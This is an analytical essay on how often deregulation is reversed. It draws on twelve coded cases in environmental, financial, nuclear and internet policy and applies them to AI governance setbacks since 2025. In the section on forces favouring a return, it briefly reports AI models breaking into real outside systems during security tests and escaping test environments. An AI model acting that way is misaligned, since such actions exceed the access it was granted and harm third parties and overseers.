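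Some orders also have effects that a successor can't undo. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents had revoked 21 per cent of orders that directly disposed of, moved or assigned government property or staff, compared with 30 per cent of other orders. In 2015, for example, Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles that the military had passed on to local police forces. Michigan's were taken to a National Guard site and blown up during target practice. When Trump revoked the order in 2017, the vehicles no longer existed, and the flow of military equipment to the police did not increase. Orders that directly affect property or staff have fallen from more than half of the total before the early 1950s to about a fifth since the 1980s. Most modern orders require agencies to start a process or follow a new procedure, which a successor can stop more easily.

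### Why the risk falls, and what that means for a repeal

Freitas-Groff and Ragusa agree that most reversals happen fairly early, but Freitas-Groff attributes this to people no longer paying attention, and Ragusa to a law's beneficiaries getting better at defending it. The difference matters after a crisis. A disaster that puts the subject back in the news could undo a policy protected by inattention, even after decades, while a policy protected by organised supporters would still have them to defend it when the public gets angry.

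The overall risk of repeal could also fall without any policy becoming safer. Suppose Congress passes 100 laws. Half are contested and face a 20 per cent risk of repeal each year, and the other half are widely accepted and face a 1 per cent risk. In the first year, Congress repeals about 10 per cent of the laws. After ten years, only about five of the contested laws remain, alongside 45 of the accepted ones, and the overall risk has fallen to about 3 per cent. A contested law that has lasted ten years, perhaps because its opponents never won an election, still faces a 20 per cent risk of repeal each year.

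Regression discontinuity avoids much of this problem, because policies that narrowly passed and policies that narrowly failed should include similar mixtures of contested and accepted policies. Freitas-Groff's results are therefore the best evidence here that passing or rejecting a policy has a lasting effect in itself. A restriction that passes and survives its early years will probably last. But more than 60 per cent of the policies that narrowly failed were still not in force a century later, so a failure to adopt a restriction often lasts just as long.

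The same should be true of a decision to remove a restriction, though none of these studies followed repealed rules to see whether they returned. A repeal creates a new status quo, which inattention and the companies that adapt to it help preserve. Ragusa's account of bargaining suggests that restoring a lost rule should be easier than a straight repeal, because it usually means passing a new law, whose sponsors can trade provisions for votes. But the restored rule is likely to differ from the old one. The thrift rules of 1989 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 both fit this description.

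### Which layers the data cover

| Layer | What researchers have measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Major repeals, and the end or restructuring of federal programmes | Amendments that weaken a law, and the return of repealed laws |
| Agency rule | Nothing in these studies | How long rules last, and how often agencies restore them |
| Executive order | Revocations and amendments | Memoranda, and the return of revoked orders |
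| Enforcement and staffing | The closure of whole agencies | Budget cuts, lost inspectors and decisions not to enforce |
| State law | Close statewide referendums | Most laws that state legislatures pass |

The lack of data on agency rules is the most serious gap, because most of the environmental and internet rollbacks were changes to such rules. Agency rules probably last longer than comparable executive orders, because changing a rule takes longer than revoking an order, but not as long as statutes, because changing a rule needs no majority in Congress. Some rules can change much faster, as the methane and net neutrality rules repeatedly have.

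Decisions not to enforce a law can also outlast the president who made them. *Persistent unilateral action* (2024) argues that a president's action can survive a successor who opposes it if it strengthens the groups that want it to continue. Its example is cannabis. Federal law still banned the drug when Obama's Justice Department largely stopped interfering with states that had legalised it, and a legal industry grew up in those states. Trump's first attorney general withdrew the Obama guidance in January 2018, but federal prosecutors did not begin a general crackdown on the industry.

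## How often have deregulatory turns been reversed?

Nobody seems to have published a count, across several fields, of how often restrictions return after deregulation, so the count below is original. It uses twelve deregulatory turns from environmental, financial, nuclear and internet policy. The count is illustrative because twelve cases are too few to measure a rate with any precision.

### What the published counts measure

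The closest published figures concern Donald Trump's first term. Brookings' *Examining some of Trump's deregulation efforts* recorded the status of 55 prominent actions on the day he left office. Of these, 37 targeted a specific Obama-era rule. The administration fully achieved its aim in 27 cases, partly achieved it in seven and failed in three. These figures cover only how rollbacks fared during the term, so they don't show how many restrictions were later restored. Brookings also chose the actions partly because they had been in the news or in court.

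One of its examples shows that the old rule does not always return when a court strikes down a rollback. On the last full day of Trump's first term, judges struck down his replacement for Obama's limits on carbon emissions from power stations. The old limits did not return, because their timetable was out of date and the Biden administration chose not to revive them. The Supreme Court had suspended those limits in 2016, before they bound anyone, so their loss was not a deregulatory turn.

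Legal Planet (2021), an environmental law blog, reported that after Joe Biden's first 100 days his administration had fully reversed 22 per cent of 210 Trump administration environmental rollbacks and had begun to act on 57 per cent. Planetizen's *Biden’s Environmental Legacy (So Far)* (2022) gives a later Washington Post tally of 81 rollbacks overturned (35 per cent), 91 targeted and 59 not targeted. By July 2024 Biden had reversed most of the rollbacks, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump’s Environmental Impact Endures, at Home and Around the World*.

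These figures can't be compared exactly because the trackers disagreed about what counts as one rollback. Columbia University's Sabin Center counted 176 deregulatory actions over the same four years. The figures also cover only one president and his successor, and they stop before Trump's return. In January 2025, the survival of much of Biden's environmental work depended on Trump, according to *Trump will determine Biden’s environmental legacy* (Bravender, 2025).

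The broadest international data, from *Structural Reforms and Elections* (Alesina, Furceri and colleagues, 2020), cover 90 countries from 1973 to 2014. They include 1,772 reforms that liberalised finance, trade, product markets or labour markets, and 620 that tightened the rules. Tightening was common, with about one such reform for every three liberalisations, but the totals do not show how often it undid an earlier liberalisation. The data also count stricter bank supervision as a liberalising reform, whereas in the count below it would be a restriction.

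### Twelve turns

| Turn | Main layer | What brought restrictions back | Time to recovery | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US environment, 1981–83 | Enforcement and staffing | Scandal, new leadership and two statutes | About three years | Strict recovery |
| US environment, 2001–08 | Agency rule | A court | A little over two years | Loose recovery |
| US environment, 2017–20 | Agency rule | Courts, then a new president and Congress | Nine months for methane, 20 for cars | Loose recovery |
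| US thrifts, 1980–82 | Statute | Mass failures and a costly rescue | Nine years from the first law | Loose recovery |
| US banks and derivatives, 1999–2000 | Statute | The 2008 crash and a change of party | Almost eleven years from the first law | Loose recovery |
| US mid-sized banks, 2018 | Statute | Nothing so far | None after eight and a half years | Persistence |
| German nuclear power, 2010 | Statute | Fukushima and state elections | About eight months | Strict recovery |
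| Italian nuclear power, 2009 | Statute | A referendum after Fukushima | Almost two years | Strict recovery |
| Swedish nuclear power, 2010 | Statute | Nothing so far | None after 16 years | Persistence |
| US net neutrality, 2014 | Agency rule | The regulator, on a new legal basis | 17 months | Loose recovery |
| US net neutrality, 2017 | Agency rule | Nothing at federal level | None after eight and a half years | Persistence |
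| US broadband privacy, 2017 | Statute | Nothing at federal level | None after more than nine and a half years | Persistence |

Restrictions returned in eight of the twelve cases. In three, they returned in full and have lasted, and in another three, the restored rules were weaker than the old ones. In the other two, the 2014 net neutrality case and the 2017–20 environmental case, strong rules returned but the government later removed at least some of them again.

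Saka, Campos and colleagues (2019), in *Financial Crises and Liberalization*, found a similar pattern in 94 countries. Governments tightened financial rules after a crisis, but a decade later their markets were as liberal as before. The evidence for European Union members was too weak to support the same conclusion.

The count leaves out these turns because they are too recent:

- the revocation of the 2023 AI safety order in January 2025
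- the repeal of the showerhead definition in April 2025
- Belgium's repeal of its nuclear phase-out in May 2025
- the easing of American bank rules since November 2025
- the repeal of the endangerment finding in February 2026
- the American reactor-licensing rules of October 2026

There will likely be more environmental cases. Sierra Club's *One Year After Trump’s Inauguration, the Damage to Environmental Policy Is Unprecedented* recounts that the EPA announced in March 2025 that it would roll back dozens of regulations, but only the rollbacks it completes will count as cases.

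### An estimate from twelve cases

Eight out of twelve is 67 per cent, but a sample this small could easily differ from the true rate. Bayesian estimation handles this by starting with a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible rate seemed before anyone looked at the cases. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible. After eight recoveries and four failures to recover, the plausibility of a rate p is proportional to p⁸(1 − p)⁴. This favours rates near two-thirds and nearly rules out the extremes. The average of the resulting distribution has a simple formula:

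estimated rate = (recoveries + 1) ÷ (turns + 2)

| Definition | Recoveries | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 8 of 12 | 9 ÷ 14 = 64% | 39% to 86% |
| Strict | 3 of 12 | 4 ÷ 14 = 29% | 9% to 54% |

If the assumptions hold, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate lies within the interval. The loose estimate is consistent with restrictions returning in less than half of cases or in more than five out of six. Some restriction is more likely than not to return after a comparable turn, but full, lasting restoration is probably the exception.

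With only twelve cases, the choice of prior matters. Suppose someone starts out believing that rules seldom return, as firmly as if they had already seen three recoveries in ten turns. Adding the twelve cases gives 11 recoveries in 22, so their estimate would be 50 per cent.

The calculation also makes three assumptions that are not quite true: that the twelve cases are a fair sample, that they are independent, and that each had the same chance of recovery.

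### How long recovery took

The average lag among the eight recoveries is almost four years, but six came within about three years and the other two took nine years or more.

| Time since the turn | Turns not yet reversed at the start | Recoveries during the period |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 12 | 2 |
| Second year | 10 | 2 |
| Third and fourth years | 8 | 2 |
| Fifth to eighth years | 6 | 0 |
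| Ninth to twelfth years | 6 | 2 |
| After twelve years | 1 | 0 |

Three turns drop out during the ninth and tenth years because they are not yet any older.

In their first four years, the twelve turns spent a combined total of about 34 years in force and six of them ended, so the recovery hazard was about 18 per cent a year. After that it was about 5 per cent a year. An average recovery rate hides this drop, so someone who knew only that two-thirds of turns had ended might overestimate how likely a five-year-old turn was to end soon.

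The four-year figure is the most reliable, because all twelve turns are at least four years old. Six had recovered within four years, which gives an estimate of 50 per cent and an interval of 25 to 75 per cent. Those six include all three strict recoveries. Both slow recoveries were in finance, and neither fully restored the old rules.

The eventual rate of reversal is less certain, because three of the four turns that persist are younger than the banking turn was when it ended. Survival analysis can allow for this by counting each turn only for as long as it has been observed. Half the turns were still in force after four years. The thrift turn ended after nine years and was one of four turns observed for that long, so the estimated share surviving falls by a quarter, to 37.5 per cent. The banking turn ended after almost eleven years, and only the Swedish turn had also lasted that long,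 so the estimate halves to about 19 per cent.

By this method, about 81 per cent of turns end within eleven years, compared with 67 per cent in the simple count. But the last step depends on two cases. If we count the financial lags from the second law in each pair instead of the first, the figure is 72 per cent.

### Famous cases

A sample of well-known turns like these twelve probably includes too many reversals. If reversed turns are twice as likely to become well known as turns that last, a fair sample with the same four cases of persistence would include only four recoveries instead of the eight in the table, and the true reversal rate would be 50 per cent. If they are three times as likely, the rate would be 40 per cent.

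Some less famous turns provide a rough check. Five of them lasted:

- Britain's repeal of the Bubble Act in 1825
- the end of the federal noise programme in 1981–82
- the whole-factory permit rule of 1981
- Sweden's removal of lending ceilings in 1985
- the 2020 rule on toxic air pollution

Restrictions returned after two others, the 2020 change to the showerhead definition and the 2004 exemption of national banks from state mortgage laws. Adding all seven to the table gives 10 recoveries in 19, or 53 per cent. This is not a fair sample either, but the fall in the rate is consistent with the argument about fame.

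A better test would start from a list compiled without regard to outcomes. QuantGov's *Deregulation Data Documentation* (2020) describes a dataset that identifies deregulatory text in the Federal Register, where American agencies publish their rules. Researchers could draw a random sample from it and follow each restriction for 20 years. But most of the changes would probably be minor, and the recovery rate for minor rules may not apply to contested ones.

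### Shared presidents, courts and disasters

Nine of the twelve turns are American, and four of those date from Trump's first term. The outcomes of those four are not independent, because the same election could have led to the reversal of all of them, and the same narrow majorities in Congress made reversal harder. Good Authority, a political science site, notes that advocates and opponents of the federal definition of protected waters have fought in court since 2014, as successive administrations have changed it. Counting each change separately would make one long dispute look like several pieces of evidence.

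The three nuclear cases also share a cause, because Fukushima tested all of them at once. If the twelve turns contain only as much information as six independent ones, and two-thirds still recover, the interval widens from 39–86 per cent to 29–90 per cent.

Shared causes can also shift the estimate. Only one of the four turns from Trump's first term recovered, compared with seven of the other eight. Counting those four as one group, the three nuclear cases as another and each remaining turn separately gives an average recovery rate of about 85 per cent across the seven groups. The simple count may therefore understate the recovery rate for American politics in general, though it may overstate the rate for the present if whatever protected the turns of 2017 and 2018 still applies.

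### Different codes

Reasonable people could code several of the cases differently. If the main restriction in the 2001–08 environmental case was the test for whether a factory's emissions had risen, the loose count falls to seven, because the more lenient test survived. The count rises to nine if California's net neutrality law counts as a recovery from the 2017 repeal. The estimated loose rate therefore ranges from 57 to 71 per cent.

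The strict count depends more on how the cases are defined and judged. It would be one, Germany, if later rises and falls in EPA enforcement disqualify the 1981–83 case and the Italian parliament's vote in September 2026 already ended Italy's restriction. It would be five if the financial cases covered only derivatives and thrifts' capital standards, where the new rules were stronger than the old. The estimated strict rate could therefore range from 14 to 43 per cent.

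Coding each presidency as a single turn also raises the loose rate, because one important restriction that returns can outweigh many that don't. The 2017–20 environmental turn appears in the table as a recovery, even though about two-thirds of its individual rollbacks were still in place in mid-2022, according to the Post's tally.

### Airlines and other economic deregulation

The choice of reference class could matter more than any of these adjustments. For example, the table contains no case like American airline deregulation, one of the best-known deregulatory turns.

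From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. The board could be slow. World Airways applied in 1967 to run cheap flights between New York and Los Angeles, and the board studied the request for more than six years before dismissing it because the evidence had gone out of date. In 1978 Congress voted by large majorities in both chambers to phase out the controls, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

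The controls have not returned. In June, the aviation lawyer Ravich (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Prepared Statement of Timothy M. Ravich* that the 1978 law is still the foundation of federal aviation policy. He calls its record mixed. Annual passenger numbers rose from about 275 million in 1978 to more than 850 million before the pandemic, and inflation-adjusted fares fell, but mergers have left the industry more concentrated. Critics have at times wanted the old system back. Ravich cites a 1987 Washington Post column with the line: "It's time to re-regulate the airlines."

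Airlines do face a growing body of consumer-protection requirements, according to Stout's testimony to the House Judiciary Committee. The government may now loosen some of these. In July 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed to let airlines display taxes and fees as prominently as the total fare, according to Cozen O'Connor's *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection* (2026). But rules about how airlines advertise fares don't set those fares, so the 1978 deregulation still counts as persisting after 48 years.

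Railways and trucking followed in 1980 and buses in 1982, when new laws freed them from much of the federal control over prices and entry (Van Doren and Firey 2017, Cato Institute). Those controls have not returned in anything like their old form either. Cable television is a counterexample. A 1984 law freed most cable companies from local limits on basic prices. Those prices then rose, and in 1992 Congress restored price regulation over a presidential veto. It loosened the rules again in 1996, so the recovery was loose, not strict.

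| Turns included | Loose recoveries | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| The original twelve | 8 of 12 | 64% |
| Adding airlines | 8 of 13 | 60% |
| Adding railways, trucking and buses as well | 8 of 16 | 50% |
| Adding cable television as well | 9 of 17 | 53% |

With all five additions, the estimated strict rate falls from 29 to 21 per cent.

A study of financial liberalisation suggests that the airline case is not unusual. In *Financial Reform*, Abiad and Mody (2005) scored 35 economies every year from 1973 to 1996 on controls such as government-set interest rates and barriers to new banks. Reversals were rare, and only two were large, in Argentina in 1982 and Venezuela in 1994. No country reversed after fully liberalising. Abiad and Mody did not choose countries because they had reversed, so their sample avoids much of the bias towards famous cases.

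As Van Doren and Firey argue, many controls on prices and entry protected established companies from competition, which may be why few people miss them. But a visible disaster can create new demand for rules meant to prevent pollution, bank failures or reactor accidents. Thrift deregulation loosened both kinds of rule, and Congress later restored the capital standards but not the caps on deposit interest.

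The distinction is imperfect, as cable television shows. Van Doren and Firey's list is also biased, because they chose landmark reforms that they regard as successes, and a deregulation that Congress soon reversed would be less likely to look like a landmark. A forecast for a safety rule should give these cases less weight than the original twelve, but still some, because some safety rules also restrict who may enter a market.

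### Recounting by layer

| Layer | Turns | Loose recoveries | Strict recoveries | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American statute | 4 | 2 | 0 | Nine and almost eleven years |
| European statute | 3 | 2 | 2 | Eight months and almost two years |
| American agency rule | 4 | 3 | 0 | Nine months to a little over two years |
| American enforcement and staffing | 1 | 1 | 1 | About three years |

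The loose column includes the strict recoveries. No turn in the table was mainly an executive order or a change in state law.

In the United States, deregulation by statute lasted longer than deregulation by agency rule, as the number of veto points would suggest. In Germany and Italy, statutes changed quickly, probably because the government normally controls the lower house and can pass a new law within months. Deregulation by statute therefore predicts a slow reversal only where passing a new statute is hard.

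The environmental trackers show the same difference within one presidency. Grist (2022) followed 211 of Trump's rollbacks with researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. It found that Biden quickly reversed many executive orders and guidance documents, but that progress slowed from mid-2021 because the remaining rollbacks were harder to undo. An early count of reversals therefore includes mostly actions that were easy to undo.

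It is harder to judge whether staffing recovered. Rabinow and Scott report in *Re & Deconstructing Federal Environmental Protections* that the EPA lost 1,462 full-time posts between 2016 and 2020 and had replaced about 66 per cent of them by 2024. But the yearly totals in the same article put staffing in 2024 slightly above the 2016 level. Neither figure shows whether the new employees had as much experience as those who left.

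### Recounting by trigger

In these cases, restrictions returned as often without a crisis as with one. They returned in four of the six deregulatory turns that were followed by a financial crisis or the Fukushima accident, and in four of the six that were not. The two exceptions in the first group were Sweden, which kept its nuclear law after Fukushima, and the 2018 easing, which was not reversed after the bank failures of 2023.

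Crises may still make reversal more likely. In Abiad and Mody's much larger sample, the share of years with a reversal rose from 2.3 per cent in normal times to 9.5 per cent during banking crises. Twelve cases are too few to detect even a large effect reliably, especially when they mix banks with internet providers. The result also depends on how the cases are coded. If the toxic-waste scandal of the early 1980s counts as a crisis, the figures become five of seven with a crisis and three of five without.

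A change of government did not usually restore regulation. Five deregulatory turns were still in force when their main opponents took office, four in the United States in 2021 and one in Sweden in 2014. Regulation recovered only after the environmental turn of 2017–20, partly with the help of courts. In the other four cases, the new government lacked a secure majority in the legislature, and for net neutrality it also lacked a majority at the regulator until 2023.

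## Do the AI governance setbacks since 2025 fit the historical pattern?

Half of the twelve past turns ended within four years. The oldest of the recent AI setbacks, the revocation of the 2023 order on AI safety, was less than two years old in early December 2026. No binding federal rule has replaced that order, but several states have passed their own laws, and Democrats, many of whom want federal rules, will control Congress from January 2027.

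### Three setbacks at different layers

Joe Biden signed the revoked order, Executive Order 14110, in October 2023. Its main binding provision required companies training the largest AI models to tell the federal government about the training and share their safety test results. The provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make these reports regular but never adopted it, so the requirement ended when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. This was deregulation at the layer of executive orders, and the restriction it removed was light, since companies had to report on a model but did not need permission to release it.

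Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws is harder to classify. A president cannot repeal a state law, and California's law on the most advanced ("frontier") models took effect weeks later. The order is only an attempt at deregulation unless a court strikes down a state law because of it or a state drops one to keep its federal funds. It may have discouraged some legislators from proposing new laws, but that would not count as deregulation here because the definition covers only existing restrictions.

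The European Union delayed part of its AI Act by statute. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its rules start to apply in stages. The most extensive requirements cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and most of them were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A law postponing them took effect six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as lifts or medical devices.

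The European Commission originally proposed tying the start date to the readiness of technical standards, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The final law sets fixed dates, so the requirements will apply without another decision unless the EU postpones them again. It might do so, as it has already postponed one set of bank rules twice. The official reason for the delay, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that the standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

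The high-risk requirements had not yet applied to anyone, so postponing them is not a deregulatory turn. The count of past turns excluded Obama's limits on power-station emissions for the same reason. But the law also weakened a duty that had applied since February 2025, which required companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure that their staff understood the systems well enough. Companies now need only take measures to support staff in learning. The law narrowed the definition of a safety component too, which affects whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. Software that stops a lift's doors closing on a passenger would still count as a safety component, but software that only sends idle lifts to busy floors would not.

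Other parts of the same law are stricter than before. From December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, sole authority over more systems. Like the EU's 2006 rewrite of its bathing-water rules, it loosens some restrictions and tightens others.

The EU did not delay its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The rules began to apply in 2025, and from 2 August 2026 the Commission could investigate developers, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Enforcement may still be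 weak. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030.

### New rules and proposals

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The vote left the states free to act, and three large ones have, but it did not restore any federal rule.

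| State law | Takes effect | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, and annual independent audits from 2028 |

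A safety framework is a document explaining how a company will test for and limit severe risks. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of these companies.

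Trump also partly changed course. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order asking developers to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that Trump had recently backed away from an earlier draft. That draft was partly a response to Mythos, a model that Anthropic, its developer, had called too dangerous to release publicly.

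The review is voluntary, and outsiders know little about it. Officials had finalised the framework by 3 August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House still had not published it.

In November the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. The Reuters report *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes their plans for bills on independent testing of advanced models and on companies' liability for harm. Two proposals already have sponsors from both parties.

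The more detailed one began in June as a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It covered subjects from workforce training to international standards as well as frontier models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July they reworked the part on frontier models into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks and to tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) adds that the bill provides for independent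 audits and that its requirements vary with a developer's size.

The other proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still an outline. Two Democrats and a Republican published it on 19 November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It too would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would give the government emergency power to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

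The sponsors disagree about state laws. The SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections than the federal minimum, while the FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in that form, it would restore a federal restriction while removing state ones, so it would both reverse earlier deregulation and deregulate further. Its preemption would still be much shorter than the ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025, which would not have replaced the state rules with federal ones.

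On 30 November, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would pursue an agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The speech suggests that AI governance has support outside the United States, but it does not count as a recovery, because Britain had not removed a rule of this kind.

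### The obstacles in Washington

Congress has not passed a statute on frontier AI safety. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That month, Democrats Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no progress since the bill was referred to committee in July.

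Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes similar difficulties in the Senate. Republican leader John Thune was working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar but had not released it. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, doubted that the parties would agree. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks and opposes preemption of state laws if the federal standard is too weak. In October she published six principles of her own (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). She wants the federal government to help test models (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

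Cantwell will probably chair the committee from January, so Republican objections there should matter less. But most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto any that Congress passes. He has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules. In September he called warnings about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the government already had great power over AI companies.

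Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Neither party has held that many seats in both chambers since the 1960s, so many Republicans would have to defy a president of their own party. Republicans have occasionally done this. In 1992, Congress restored price controls on cable television over George H. W. Bush's veto, the only time it overrode him. In January 2021, it overrode Trump's veto of the annual defence bill, the only override of his first term. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could try to attach AI rules to that kind of bill, which has to pass every year.

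### Coding the setbacks

| Setback | Main layer | Is it a deregulatory turn? | Code in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of the 2023 AI order, January 2025 | Executive order | Yes | Censored |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Executive order, aimed at state law | Not unless a state law falls because of it | Not counted |
| Changes to the EU's AI Act, July 2026 | Statute | Yes, but a small one, because the main change postponed rules not yet in force | Censored |

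The first code depends on what counts as a restriction. The June 2026 review serves some of the same purpose as the 2023 order, since officials again learn about powerful models from their developers. But developers can lawfully decline to take part, so the review is not a restriction. If companies cannot in practice refuse a White House request, the case could be coded as a loose recovery after about 16 months, close to the 17 months that net neutrality rules took to return in 2015.

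The state laws are another reason to code it as a recovery. The count of past turns treated the 2017 repeal of net neutrality as persisting despite California's law, because most Americans lived in states without such a law. That argument is weaker for AI, because an internet provider can treat customers in California differently from those in Texas, but anyone in the country can read a safety framework once a company has published it. If the state laws count, the recovery took about 11 months, from the revocation to the start of California's law. But the federal government lost its mandatory source of information about models in 2025 and still has none, so the case stays censored here.

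Developers of frontier models face more binding rules now than in January 2025, counting the state laws and the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The revocation removed one federal duty, and most of the new rules come from governments that Trump does not control.

If the EU's high-risk requirements for stand-alone systems start on 2 December 2027, they will be 16 months late. If the postponement counts as a deregulatory turn, that start would be a recovery about as fast as the faster past cases. It would be a loose recovery, because the requirements will cover fewer products under the narrower definition of a safety component.

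The lack of a federal recovery so far is not unusual. The revocation is now a little over 22 months old, and only three of the twelve past turns had ended by that age: the German nuclear law, the environmental turn of 2017–20 and the first loss of net neutrality.

### Forces that favour a return

AI incidents have been visible and frequent enough to influence politicians. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports four cases, disclosed by the company between July and September 2026, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. When Sara Jacobs presented the SAFE AI Act, she cited models that had escaped test environments and hacked other companies, just as sponsors of crisis legislation typically cite the crisis.

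But these incidents look more like the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, after which the push for stricter rules faded, than like Fukushima or the thrift failures. They did not empty whole towns or cost taxpayers billions. AI incidents could have more effect if they keep happening, because each one puts the subject back in the news.

Public opinion also favours regulation. Most voters in a Reuters poll published in October thought that Trump's administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and wanted new rules. The poll was about AI itself, so it is better evidence than Gallup's general question about regulating business. It does not show whether the loosening of 2025 caused the demand for new rules, as the thermostat theory predicts. People could instead be reacting to AI becoming more capable and more widely used.

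People who want AI rules also do not necessarily want the rules that were lost. Many voters object to data centres because of the electricity they use. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate's new majority, listed protecting consumers from higher energy bills among his priorities for 2027. Congress could respond to public concern with a law on electricity prices without regulating frontier models.

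The Democrats' new majorities will have powers that don't depend on Trump. Committee chairs can demand documents and make executives testify under oath, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has already called for this. In October senior House Democrats asked five companies to describe their security practices and report unintended actions by their AI tools. Similar House investigations led to Anne Gorsuch's resignation from the EPA in 1983, and Congress passed stricter waste laws while Ronald Reagan was still president.

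Net neutrality is a less encouraging precedent, because the House voted to restore the rules in 2019 but the Republican Senate did not pass the bill. The Democrats will control both chambers this time, so a bill could reach the president. But in 1983 investigators could show that the EPA was failing to enforce laws Congress had already passed, whereas there is no comparable federal law on frontier AI for an agency to neglect.

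The states have been more active than they were in most of the past cases. If large developers already publish frameworks and report incidents in California, a similar federal duty would add little to their compliance costs. Companies may prefer one national law to several different state laws, which would give them a reason to negotiate. In return, they would probably ask for the federal law to preempt state laws.

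### Forces that make it slower or weaker

Courts restored several environmental rules, but they can do little about the revoked order, because presidents are not bound by the procedures that agencies must follow. Courts matter more for the state laws. The Ninth Circuit's decision on California's net neutrality law suggests that a federal preference for light regulation cannot by itself override a state law. Developers or the government could still challenge the state laws on other grounds, such as free speech.

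The industry has a lot of money at stake. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the November election, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development and partly because they doubted that heavy spending on AI would pay off. In August 2025, investors and technology executives had launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. The fund fits Mancur Olson's theory that small groups with a lot to lose have a political advantage.

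Olson's theory fits AI less well than it fits banking, though, because AI companies disagree with one another. Anthropic endorsed California's law before it passed, and in September some of the strongest warnings about frontier models came from the industry. Banks rarely asked Congress for stricter supervision. Companies can also support some rules to avoid tougher ones. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator who rejected Trump's "hoax" label, wanted companies to design their own regulation and Congress to write parts of it into law afterwards.

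Rivalry with China is a stronger argument against AI rules than foreign competition was in most past cases. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September that a moratorium on AI development would cost America its edge over China, and that companies could regulate themselves. The closest parallel is the EU's decision to postpone bank rules because the United States had not adopted its own version. Johnson's argument is stronger against a pause in development than against a duty to report incidents, which need not slow development much. Some officials regard the most capable models as a security risk, and the June order shows that national security can also be a reason for oversight.

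The biggest difference from the past cases is that there is little earlier law to restore. The EPA could go back to existing statutes in 1983, and the German parliament could go back to a recent policy in 2011. The United States has never had a statute on frontier AI safety, so most of the requirements in the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would be new at the federal level.

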